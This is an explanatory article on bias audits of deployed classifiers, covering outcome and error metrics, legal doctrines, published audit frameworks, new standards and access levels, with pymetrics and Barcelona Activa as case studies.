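# Auditing Deployed Classifiers for Bias: Procedure, Tools and the Limits of Explanations as Evidence

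## What a bias audit is and what it can claim

A bias audit is a structured test of whether an automated decision system treats groups of people differently, and whether any difference amounts to discrimination or harm. Auditors have examined systems that screen job applicants, flag benefit claims for suspected fraud and match faces for the police. They compare groups that differ in a protected trait, which is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, that the law limits as a basis for treating people differently. Some organisations audit their own systems, journalists and researchers audit other organisations' systems without asking permission, and a few laws now require audits. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools.

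*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes auditing in general as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against preset criteria. Urman et al. (2024) repeat a distinction between functionality audits, which examine how an algorithm works, and impact audits, which examine its outputs for bias and other distortions. A bias audit may need both, because a gap in the outputs does not show what caused it.

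### Scores, thresholds and the four cells

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, here usually "select" or "reject". In many classifiers, the model computes a score from a person's data, often a number between 0 and 1, and a rule then compares that score with a threshold. Raising the threshold selects fewer people without changing the model.

Pymetrics, a hiring software vendor whose clients include large banks and manufacturers, has applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that are supposed to measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each job, the company trains a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in that role from that of random people in its database. Applicants who score above 0.5 are labelled "recommend" and those who score below it "do not recommend". *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani,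 Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that went through this system and found that it recommended 58.2% of applicants per position on average.

A model is trained to predict a label, a recorded outcome that an auditor may later check the model against. At pymetrics the label amounts to "plays like our present staff". An employer may hope that people who play like its staff would also do the job well, but an auditor who checks the model against this label has checked only whether it predicts similar play, not job performance.

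A confusion matrix sorts cases into four cells by decision and label. The worked example from here on is an invented hiring screen. Group A has 2,000 applicants, including 1,000 who are qualified. The screen selects 1,000 applicants from Group A, including 800 who are qualified. Group B has 500 applicants, including 200 who are qualified. The screen selects 190 applicants from Group B, including 150 who are qualified.

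| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (true positive) | 800 | 150 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negative) | 200 | 50 |
| Unqualified but selected (false positive) | 200 | 40 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negative) | 800 | 260 |
| All applicants | 2,000 | 500 |

"Positive" here means selected, so the people with grounds to complain are the false negatives. In a fraud detector, a positive decision is usually an accusation, so they are the false positives. The example also assumes that someone knows which rejected applicants were qualified, but an employer rarely finds out how a person it turned away would have performed.

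### The model and the process around it

An applicant's outcome depends on more than the model, including how the data is preprocessed beforehand. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues audited pymetrics in the summer of 2020. Their paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, reports that the company by default dropped players who had missed more than two games and filled remaining gaps with the median value for that feature. If members of one group lose their internet connection more often, more of their data will be medians rather than their own results, and the classifier will score their records like any others.

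After a model scores an applicant, the outcome still depends on the threshold and on the people who use the output. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics typically set its cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles but let clients change them. Bommasani and colleagues add that some clients see the results as red, yellow and green, and others in five tiers. Two employers could therefore run the same model and treat the same applicant differently.

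An audit in Barcelona shows how much of a selection process can happen outside the model. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined roughly 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, from 2017 to 2022. When an employer submits a vacancy, an analyst at the agency turns it into filters and keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, reads the profiles it returns and draws up a shortlist by hand. The employer then interviews and hires. Nobody documented how analysts chose keywords or why they left a candidate out, and the agency kept no record of the profiles the search excluded.

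Men and women did about equally well over the whole process, but within the middle salary band women reached the shortlist at 0.786 times the rate of men. No candidates aged 55 and over appeared in the pipeline, though they made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Testing only the search software on candidates in the database could not have revealed that absence, because there would have been no older candidates to test. It is also unclear how much of the gap for women came from TalentClue's ranking and how much from the analysts, because the vendor did not disclose its matching logic to the agency or the auditors.

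### Who carries out the audit

Audits differ by the auditor's relationship to the auditee, the organisation whose system is being tested. The auditee's own staff carry out an internal audit, while outsiders carry out an external one. A cooperative audit is an external audit in which the auditee gives the outsiders privileged access, for instance to source code. In an adversarial audit, the auditors work without the auditee's help, using whatever access they can lawfully obtain.

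Sources use these terms differently, which can mislead readers. Eticas, which audits algorithms, uses "internal" in its *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) for independent auditors who work alongside the developers, which is a cooperative audit in the terms above. Cen and Alur use "external" for auditors hired by the organisation and "third-party" for those it does not hire, such as regulators and journalists. A reader told that a system passed an "external audit" therefore needs to know who paid for it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks auditors by independence, from self-review up to an auditor who has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the auditee. Most third-party algorithmic audits today do not reach the top rank because the auditee pays for them.

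An audit paid for by the company being audited can still be credible, but it needs safeguards. The company pymetrics paid for the audit by Wilson and colleagues, and some of its employees co-authored the paper. The auditors took the money as a grant to their university, received all of it before they delivered any findings, put the contract online and kept the final say over the paper's text. They also agreed in advance not to question the company's choice of fairness test or examine combinations of traits, such as Black men or Asian women. They did not investigate whether the company's games measure anything relevant to a job. Within those limits, they found that the code did what pymetrics said it did. This finding about the software is real but narrow, and it does not establish that the tool is fair, because much of what that claim would require was not tested.

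Adversarial auditors avoid such bargains but have less access to the system. According to the Eticas guide, they can begin only once the system is in use and its effects are visible, and they do not aim to assess the whole system conclusively. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs. They concede that this access cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

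Every finding also describes a particular period. At Barcelona Activa, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor who looked at only one year would have reported a different gap depending on the year.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination, and much of the auditing literature has adopted the distinction. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact is the theory that a neutral practice may be unlawful if it burdens a protected group without adequate justification. This theory goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in the Duke Power case, which established that discrimination can occur without intent, according to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025). European equality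 law has a comparable concept, indirect discrimination.

If the invented screen took group membership as an input and marked group B down for it, that would be disparate treatment. Suppose instead that it applied the same rule to everyone, marking down anyone with a gap in their employment history, and that members of group B had more gaps. The complaint would then be disparate impact. Employment gaps would be a proxy, which is an input that is not a protected trait but is correlated with one.

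Wilson and colleagues note that people who build models often take avoiding disparate treatment to mean only excluding protected traits from the inputs. This rule is easy to check but weaker than it looks, because many inputs that each correlate slightly with a trait can together identify it well. Deleting the column marked "sex" may therefore change very little.

### Five claims that need different evidence

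The word "biased" can stand for any of five claims:

1. **Outcomes:** groups receive the favourable decision at different rates.
2. **Errors:** the classifier makes mistakes more often for one group than for another.
3. **Cause:** a protected trait, or a proxy for it, drives the decision.
4. **Loss:** people lost something because of it, such as a job or a benefit.
5. **Law:** the law forbids what happened.

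Evidence of unequal outcomes is the easiest to get. An auditor needs only the decisions and each person's group to compute selection rates, the share of each group that receives the favourable decision. Unequal rates can occur without any errors. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants in group A are qualified, and 200 of the 500 in group B. A screen that made no mistakes would select 50% of group A and 40% of group B. To select 50% of group B as well, it would have to take 250 people, at least 50 of them unqualified, so equal rates can occur with errors. To measure errors, an auditor needs labels that record who was qualified, and has to justify those labels.

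Unequal errors do not identify a cause. A classifier may do worse on a small group because it had few examples to learn from, or because its inputs measure that group less precisely. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, similarly warns that a decision may correlate with gender only because gender correlates with something relevant to the task, such as education. Ferrara also describes the reverse case, which is harder to catch. A model can favour a group through one input and penalise it through another, so that the effects cancel in the totals while individuals still face different rules depending on who they are.

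Inspecting a model's inputs is not enough to determine whether it is biased. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the pymetrics models they inspected took in no demographic data and no obvious proxies such as postcodes. Bommasani and colleagues, working with data from the company's deployed models, still found positions where the recommendations had an adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a disparity large enough to require justification under US employment standards. These findings are compatible. To show that a trait or proxy drives a decision, an auditor has to vary it and see whether the decision changes, or establish the effect through another causal argument.

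Even if the auditor shows that, it may not have changed the outcome for anyone. If a signal of group membership lowers an applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, the applicant still gets through. A person may also overrule the classifier. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, reasoning that no employer can read by hand the 2,404 applications that the average position attracts. That seems reasonable for hiring on this scale, but it would not be everywhere. They cite earlier work on smaller applicant pools in which people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time.

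Evidence of loss therefore requires records of what happened to people after they were classified, and often nobody has kept them. Barcelona Activa does not systematically record what happens after it hands over a shortlist, so its data can show who was left off the shortlist but not who failed to get a job. Losses can also accumulate across employers. Among applicants who applied to ten pymetrics positions, 4% received "do not recommend" from all ten, more than chance would predict. Those applicants are worse off than someone turned down by one firm, but comparing group rates at any single firm would not identify them.

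A proven loss may still be lawful, because disparate impact doctrine allows an employer to justify the practice that produced the disparity. The auditor's statistics are not enough to determine whether that justification holds. Numerical benchmarks also depend on the jurisdiction. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a group's selection rate warrants scrutiny if it is below 80% of the most selected group's rate. Galdón-Clavell used the rule in Barcelona only as a benchmark, and notes that neither EU nor Spanish law has an equivalent number.

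The law can also forbid a system on grounds that have little to do with group disparities. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A comparison of SyRI's error rates across groups would have been evidence for a different legal claim.

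## Published frameworks for auditing algorithms

An auditor of the invented hiring screen can follow one of several published procedures. Some suit outsiders working without the employer's help, some suit the company's own staff, and others suit independent certifiers. The choice can also affect whether the audit finds bias, because the frameworks define bias differently.

### Auditing from outside

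Methods for auditing algorithms from the outside derive from the audit study, a field experiment that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the employment version, researchers send employers equally strong fictitious CVs under different names, such as Emily or Lakisha, and compare the replies. Because researchers assign the names at random, they can attribute a consistent gap in replies to the name.

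*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) adapted this idea to internet platforms and described five designs. The simplest is a code audit, in which researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. Air travel provided a precedent. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system for travel agents, and skewed its search results towards its own flights. In 1984 US regulators required operators of such systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria ranked the flights and how much weight each carried. Sandvig and colleagues doubt that reading code would reveal as much today. The discussion site Reddit published most of its ranking code, but expert programmers still disagreed about what one part did and could investigate only by running data through the code.

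In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask people what a platform showed them. This leaves the platform undisturbed, but memory is unreliable and the researchers vary nothing, so the answers cannot establish a cause. In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated queries and records the results, which cannot establish a cause either. In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users who differ in a chosen trait. This gives researchers experimental control but feeds the platform false data. In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer testers replace the programs. Sandvig and colleagues considered this design the most promising, partly because US computer-misuse law seemed to threaten people who ran scripts more than people who hired testers.

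Auditors have used some of the five designs more than others. Jack Bandy's review of 62 audits, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), found that 30 used direct scraping, 12 used sock puppets and only four examined code. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), researchers still infer an algorithm's behaviour from its outputs in most empirical work on platforms.

To audit the invented screen, a researcher following Sandvig and colleagues would first find out how applications enter the system. If the employer has an open web form, the researcher could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name. A consistent gap in outcomes between the paired applications would be evidence that the name affects the decision. The researcher still would not know that the screen selected 190 of the 500 real applicants in group B, because only the employer has those records.

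Such tests also waste the time of people who never agreed to take part. Sandvig and colleagues accept this only for questions of great public importance. They contrast audit studies with a 2001 project on customer service in which a Columbia business professor sent New York restaurants false letters alleging food poisoning. The owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

Eticas's guide to adversarial audits adds the planning around a test. It is meant for journalists, social scientists, civil society groups and affected communities. Auditors choose a system, study its context, map the people it affects, check feasibility, build alliances with affected groups and design a method. They then collect and analyse data and make recommendations. The guide's seven methods include ethnographic work, comparisons of outputs and versions of Sandvig and colleagues' designs.

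Early on, the auditor checks whether an audit is feasible by looking for four things: access to any part of the system, open-source code or a public record, access to affected communities, and a way to observe inputs or outputs, even indirectly. Any one of these is enough to continue. When Eticas audited VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of gender-based violence, it could not obtain the original database. But it found a public record of homicide victims that covered a subset of the cases and, through a charity called the Ana Bella Foundation, reached women who had experienced violence.

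An auditor of the hiring screen could similarly look for rejected applicants, perhaps through a trade union. Their accounts could reveal problems that no one had thought to test for, such as a form that does not work with a screen reader. But people who come forward are not a random sample of applicants, so the auditor could not calculate a selection rate from them.

Outside auditors decide for themselves what counts as a problem and can usually publish what they find. They cannot make the employer fix it.

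### Auditing from inside

A company's own team can see much more of a system than outside auditors can. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) describes a procedure, called SMACTR after its five stages, for such teams to use before a system's launch. It borrows from industries with longer auditing traditions. Makers of medical devices, for instance, must keep a design history file that documents how they developed a product and assessed its risks.

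| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for and whom it could harm | Product team: statement of principles, product requirements. Auditors: ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Identify who built what, interview them and begin listing ways the system could fail | Stakeholder map, system overview, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the development records exist | Auditors: checklist. Product team: model cards, which describe a model's intended use and performance, and datasheets, which describe how a dataset was collected |
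| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results, chart of each risk's likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the aims set during scoping | Final risk analysis, design history file, summary report. Jointly with engineers: plan for reducing the risks |

An auditor using this procedure would start with the product requirements and a discussion of who suffers if the hiring screen is wrong, and would do little with the screen itself at first. The discussion has to settle whether it is worse to reject 50 qualified people in group B or to select 40 unqualified ones, because a change that reduces one error may increase the other. Raji and colleagues argue that nobody can make this choice without stating the organisation's values.

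"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" illustrates the possible outcomes of an internal audit with two hypothetical products, and in both cases the company decides what to do. A photo booth that detects smiles performs worse for some groups, so the company could retrain the model on more diverse faces and launch the booth. An error in a tool that screens for child abuse could separate a family or leave a child in danger, so the company might delay or cancel the project.

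If a classifier performs unequally across groups, engineers will want to know how close to parity is close enough. Raji and colleagues raise this question but do not answer it. Safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and the paper suggests that something similar could be developed for ethics. It also acknowledges that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they are auditing.

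The procedure is hard to use without the audited company's cooperation. *A Code-Level Audit of X* is an external audit based on part of the codebase. It lists the points during mapping and artifact collection where the audit could go no further, and where an internal auditor would have asked engineers or checked undisclosed settings.

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) wrote *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* for executives, technical teams and regulators, mainly in health care, though they have applied the same approach in finance and criminal justice. The process begins with an inventory, because many organisations buy their algorithms and may not know how many they have. Staff list every algorithm in use or development, and a senior executive becomes the "steward" responsible for the list. The organisation then screens each algorithm for bias, retrains or suspends those that fail, and sets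 up recurring audits and documentation.

The screening step compares an algorithm's ideal target, what it ought to predict, with its actual target. One family of algorithms was supposed to find patients with complex health needs who would benefit from extra help, but it predicted future health-care costs instead. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because they face more barriers to care, so a Black patient and a white patient with the same score could have very different needs. Checking the accuracy of the cost predictions would not have revealed this, because they were accurate for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues call this mismatch between targets label choice bias and report that it was far more common in their work than a model predicting the right target inaccurately.

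For the hiring screen, this step would start with the label "qualified". If that label was based on ratings by managers who undervalued people from group B, every error rate calculated from it would contain the same distortion.

Even with a trustworthy label, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same table if they use different frameworks. Obermeyer and colleagues consider an algorithm biased if people with the same score have different needs depending on their group. To apply this test to the screen, an auditor can treat its decision as a score with two levels and being qualified as the "need". Among selected applicants, 80% of group A and 79% of group B are qualified. Among rejected applicants, the figures are 20% and 16%. These differences are small, but the screen selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.76, which the four-fifths rule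 would flag.

The Playbook tells organisations to retrain an algorithm that fails, or to stop using it if retraining does not work. But each organisation chooses the ideal target, its own executive oversees the process, and none of the four steps involves publishing the results.

### The criticism that the field lacks standards

With this much freedom, saying that a system "has been audited" conveys little. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, tried to find out what auditors do. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to algorithmic audits, held ten interviews with leading figures and then sent a survey to contacts at all the organisations. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit.

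Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Most had built their own, often for a particular use. The head of internal audit at a social media company told the researchers, "There are literally no standards". Outsiders could rarely check the custom methods. Of 43 auditors asked for a link to their process, seven supplied any documentation and four linked to results. Several cited confidentiality agreements with clients.

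In the survey, 28 of 43 auditors (65%) said they had no commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time. Four in five had recommended changes that the auditee never made.

These figures come from a small group of respondents, mostly in the US. Sixteen were in the UK and 18 in the EU, and only one auditor replied from each of Africa, Asia and South America. The survey predates most of the current rules and standards, so the 7% may be out of date. It is still useful evidence of how the field worked when companies were already advertising their audits.

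Although 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits, 75 people ranked accreditation, a formal check on who may call themselves an auditor, last among 13 possible regulatory measures. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommend considering it, but warn that it could become a rubber stamp or exclude the journalists and community groups who have exposed harmful systems. The second risk is serious because a scheme that recognised only paid professionals would exclude most of the people for whom Eticas wrote its guide.

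Respondents were also split on whether the law should define what an audit involves (47%) or only provide standards and guidelines (53%). Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm, feared a legal definition would be too narrow.

### Criteria written in advance

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors can set the criteria before they start, as financial auditors do. They define a "criterion audit" as an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. Each criterion must be specific enough for the auditor to give an unambiguous answer from the available evidence. The criteria and at least some of the results are public, and the auditors need standardised training and accreditation. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits, and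 disclose that interest.

The procedure has five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The auditee submits documents as evidence for each criterion.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report with a result for each criterion and an overall opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate recording whether it passed.

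Lam and colleagues prefer that the auditee run the bias tests and the auditor check the work. They argue that people who run tests lack the distance to judge how rigorous those tests were. They concede that direct testing by the auditor may guard better against rubber-stamping. An auditor who sees only what the auditee submits could miss a problem that the auditee overlooked or left out.

A framework written for New York's audit law has 14 main criteria. Eight concern the analysis of disparate impact, three concern governance and three concern risk assessment. An auditor of the hiring screen would first establish what the tool does, then ask the employer to define a favourable outcome and defend the definition. "Selected by the screen", "invited to interview" and "hired" could each produce a different impact ratio. Auditors are supposed to use the findings from each part in the other two.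 If the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should question a disparate impact analysis that leaves out page position.

The 14 main criteria require the employer to calculate impact ratios properly, disclose them and test the differences for statistical significance, but none sets a minimum ratio. The invented screen could therefore satisfy the criteria with its ratio of 0.76. Its certificate would show that the employer had examined the disparity competently, but not that the disparity was acceptable.

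A law or standard could supply the missing number. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes *TSFARAIS*, an Indian standard that combines a risk questionnaire with thresholds for unfair bias and methods for testing against them. But Ferrara shows that fixed thresholds produce false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Suppose the hiring screen also had ten applicants from a third group. Selecting four of them would give an impact ratio of 0.8, and selecting three would give 0.6, so a single decision would determine whether the screen met the four-fifths rule.

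Algorithm auditing also lacks some features of financial auditing. Financial auditors choose among four defined types of opinion, including a "disclaimer" when they decline to give one, and investors know what each means. Lam and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Financial auditing has long-established rules on independence, whereas little prevented an AI auditor from attracting clients by making its audits easy to pass. Accountants call it "opinion shopping" when clients look for a lenient auditor. Written criteria make such leniency easier to detect if auditors all have to use the same ones.

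### Standards issued since 2025

IEEE (2025), an engineering association, published IEEE 7003-2024, a standard on algorithmic bias, in January 2025 and offers it free of charge. It describes how to choose validation data, how to state the limits within which an algorithm should be used, and how to keep users from misreading the algorithm's output. The standard is written for people who create algorithms, but an auditor of a deployed classifier could use it as a list of things the developer should have documented.

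The closest thing to accreditation is ISO/IEC 42006, which the International Organization for Standardization published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). It sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies and processes for governing AI. The UK's standards body presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers (BSI, 2025). Certifying a management system does not establish how a particular classifier treats a particular group, so the employer with the invented screen could hold a certificate and still select group B at 0.76 times the rate of group A.

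A draft European standard, prEN 18283, comes closer to what a bias auditor needs. The German standards body, DIN, lists it as *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), with an English draft dated November 2026. It covers assessing and treating bias that comes from data or from an algorithm's design, in the context of the EU's AI Act. Its scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification", so the companies may set part of the criteria for passing. *Standardised bias?* raises doubts about whether the European standards bodies can feasibly and legitimately deal with questions of fundamental rights.

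None of these documents settles who may audit or who should pay the auditors. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) found that rules on auditors' independence, conflicts of interest and rotation between firms were still lacking, and that the AI Act requires external audits only for certain high-risk systems. For the most advanced general-purpose models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommended that the field create an accreditation programme.

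### Matching a framework to a situation

The frameworks can be combined. For example, an external certifier might rely on documents from an internal audit, and a journalist might use a sock puppet test within Eticas's plan.

| Situation | Framework | Who sets the pass mark | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher wants to test an online system without the operator's help | Sandvig and colleagues | The researcher | Readers of the study | Publicity, possibly legal action |
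| A journalist or community group suspects harm but has little access | Eticas | The auditors, after studying the context | The public | Recommendations that nobody has to follow |
| A company wants to review its own system before launch | Raji and colleagues | The company, from its stated principles | Management and the product team | A plan for fixes, a delay or cancellation |
| An organisation uses many algorithms, including some it bought | Obermeyer and colleagues | The organisation, by defining the ideal target | The steward and oversight group | Retraining, suspension or withdrawal |
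| An independent auditor has to certify compliance with a rule | Lam and colleagues | The law or standard, as the criteria interpret it | The public, at least in part | A published failure, plus any penalty in the law |

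## Setting the question and securing access

Whichever framework auditors follow, they should write down exactly what they will measure before they see any data. Otherwise they can try several versions of the question and keep the answer they like, perhaps without realising it.

### Fixing the question in writing

For the invented hiring screen, the written question could include these choices:

| Choice | Example | How a later change could alter the result |
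|---|---|---|
| Decision | The screen's "select" or "reject", not the final job offer | Recruiters may widen or narrow the gap afterwards |
| Version | The model and threshold in use from January to June | A new threshold changes every selection rate |
| Population and period | Everyone who completed an application in those months | Leaving out one bad month can hide a gap |
| Groups | A and B, as applicants described themselves | Merging groups can average a disparity away |
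| Comparison group | The most selected group with at least 30 applicants | A tiny group with a high rate can become the benchmark |
| Unit of analysis | Each job separately | Pooling jobs can create a gap or conceal one |
| Metric | Impact ratio | Error rates may give a milder picture |
| Size of gap | A ratio below 0.8 | An auditor can pick a cut-off that the system just passes |

The choice of metric alone could change the audit's main finding. The screen's selection rates for the two groups are 50% and 38%, but its true positive rates, the shares of qualified applicants it selects, are 80% and 75%. An employer who had seen all four numbers would probably prefer to publish the true positive rates.

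The comparison group matters most when some groups are small. Suppose the screen selects seven of ten applicants from a third group. That group becomes the benchmark, so group A's impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.71 and group B's from 0.76 to 0.54. A minimum group size avoids this, but an auditor who sets it after seeing the rates can choose the result.

The unit of analysis can make a disparity disappear entirely. Suppose the employer was hiring for a warehouse and an office:

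| | Group A selected | Group B selected |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 900 of 1,500 (60%) | 135 of 225 (60%) |
| Office | 100 of 500 (20%) | 55 of 275 (20%) |
| Both jobs | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 190 of 500 (38%) |

Within each job the groups do equally well. The pooled gap exists because over half of group B applied for the office job, where the screen rejects most people. Pooling can also hide disparities. When Bommasani and colleagues combined all pymetrics positions, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule, but about one position in ten had an adverse impact on Black applicants. They argue for testing each position because US guidelines apply the standard job by job. Testing by position is the better default for a hiring screen, though it would miss an employer who steered group B towards the office job.

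In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) measured how far such choices can move a result. They built 61,440 versions of a model that predicts whether low-income people have public health insurance, then scored each version in 28 ways. They varied whether to merge racial minorities into one group, whether to leave some groups out, and whether to test on everyone or only on some people, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens. The metric was the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate, so 0 meant no gap and 1 meant the largest possible gap. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 on the full test data with all groups kept separate, but 0 under another evaluation.

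Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this freedom "fairness hacking". The spread in their results is probably wider than most auditors would see, because a few people could change the score a lot. When groups are kept separate, the metric is the widest gap between any two of them, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the training data. *Problematic Machine Behavior* warns that auditors can almost always find some metric that suggests inequity, while organisations can find one that suggests the opposite.

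### Tolerance and the burden of proof

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that starts from a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The auditor first sets a tolerance, η. If the two groups' selection rates are s_A and s_B, the system complies when

|s_A − s_B| − η ≤ 0.

The invented screen has a gap of 0.12, which fails if the tolerance is 0.10 and passes if it is 0.15. Auditors therefore have to set the tolerance before they measure the gap.

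The auditor also has to choose what to presume. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, it takes evidence to overturn that presumption, so the company benefits from handing over as little data as possible. Presuming non-compliance gives the company a reason to share more. New York's Local Law 144 requires enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but does not state which presumption applies. Cen and Alur point out that this requirement may be impossible to satisfy, because a test can reject a presumption of compliance but cannot confirm it with statistical significance, however much data the employer supplies.

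An auditor who runs many tests will find some gaps by chance, so the written question should list every planned comparison. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing large language models for fairness, goes further. On 29 October 2026, its developers publicly registered their hypotheses, their exclusions and a list of what they would not test. But registration does not guarantee good questions. In the first field test, human reviewers with a checklist found defects in the test items that a structural check had missed.

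A contract can serve the same purpose. Before their audit of pymetrics, Wilson and colleagues signed one that fixed five questions, including whether the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and whether a client could get a biased model through the checks. The contract made the questions hard for either side to change later. The disadvantage was that the company had a say in choosing them.

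### What each level of access can support

The written question determines what access the auditor needs. The table relates seven kinds of access to the five claims set out earlier, about outcomes, errors, cause, loss and law.

| Access | What it can support | Cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Published information | Leads, such as a protected trait on a list of inputs; outcomes if the company publishes rates | Cheap, but the company chooses what to publish |
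| Logged decisions | Outcomes, if the log records groups; errors, if it also has sound labels | Privacy, and missing data on groups |
| Queries to the live system | Cause, for inputs the auditor varies; outcomes, with a realistic set of applicants | Limits on queries; the company may recognise the tests |
| Scores | The same claims as the decisions they accompany, plus effects too small to cross the threshold | Vendors may treat scores as confidential |
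| Model weights | Cause, with unlimited tests and a view of the model's workings | Trade secrets, security and technical skill |
| Training data | Possible reasons for a disparity, such as missing groups or distorted labels | Serious privacy risks; does not show how the final model behaves |
| Internal documents | Law, through evidence of purpose and justification; loss, if they include records of what happened to people | Confidentiality and gaps in the record |

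Cen and Alur explain that training data cannot replace access to the model, because developers can train many different models on the same data, and those models may treat groups differently. The training procedure cannot replace the model either. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked about that weighting, but would have needed the finished system to find out what people were shown. Auditors can test the system directly by querying it, and can repeat the queries after an update without learning how the developers changed the model.

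*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that black-box access, which only lets auditors query the model, is too weak on its own. The paper describes three fuller kinds of access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access gives auditors the whole model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Outside-the-box access covers material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

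Their main objection is that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so queries can prove that a fault exists but cannot rule one out. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thought to try. An auditor of the hiring screen might swap applicants' names, find no effect and never test employment gaps, the input that lowers group B's scores. Queries also do not separate the model's effects from those of any filter placed in front of it. A developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the flaw.

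These objections apply to claims about cause and to assurances that no fault exists. They matter much less when the claim is only that outcomes differ. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access under Local Law 144, because the law concerns impact and the figures it requires are rates. An auditor with a complete log of decisions may not even need to query the classifier.

In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated a tax-office algorithm that flagged childcare benefit claims for fraud. According to *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), the institute had only confusion matrices for different groups and could not query the model or see the inputs. The institute's analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

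Zaccour and colleagues also simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health coverage, to see which restrictions on data mislead auditors. Confusion matrices remained reliable after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy, unless the sample was small or the noise extreme. Synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble real ones, were much less reliable. They understated every disparity in the real data, and the records from one generator showed parity regardless of the true gap. Auditors who queried a model without one of its important inputs also tended to underestimate large disparities, and might not know that the input was missing. An auditor offered synthetic records would do better to ask for totals from the real data.

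Logs are enough to measure a disparity, so an auditor should not delay that work while negotiating for access to the model. Explaining the disparity usually takes more than logs, and how much more depends on the system. Casper and colleagues write largely about big neural networks, whereas the pymetrics code that Wilson and colleagues read used 64 features and a fairly simple type of model.

### Routes to access

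When a company agrees to an audit, how independent the audit can be depends on the contract. Wilson and colleagues could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. They did not reveal their tests in advance, and stayed vague about them even when they needed the company's technical help. In return, they worked only inside a virtual machine that pymetrics supplied, so that the company's code would not leak.

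The auditors still had to trust pymetrics to some extent. They received code from seven client projects, but pymetrics selected the samples, and only one project came with its data. To check that the code matched what the company used, they watched an employee train and deploy a model.

Bommasani and colleagues also received material from the same company, but theirs was logged scores and recommendations from real applications. Their agreement gave pymetrics 30 days to review a paper and request the removal of confidential information, but no veto over the findings. It also barred the researchers from sharing the data and required them to delete it when the agreement ended, which makes the results harder for others to check.

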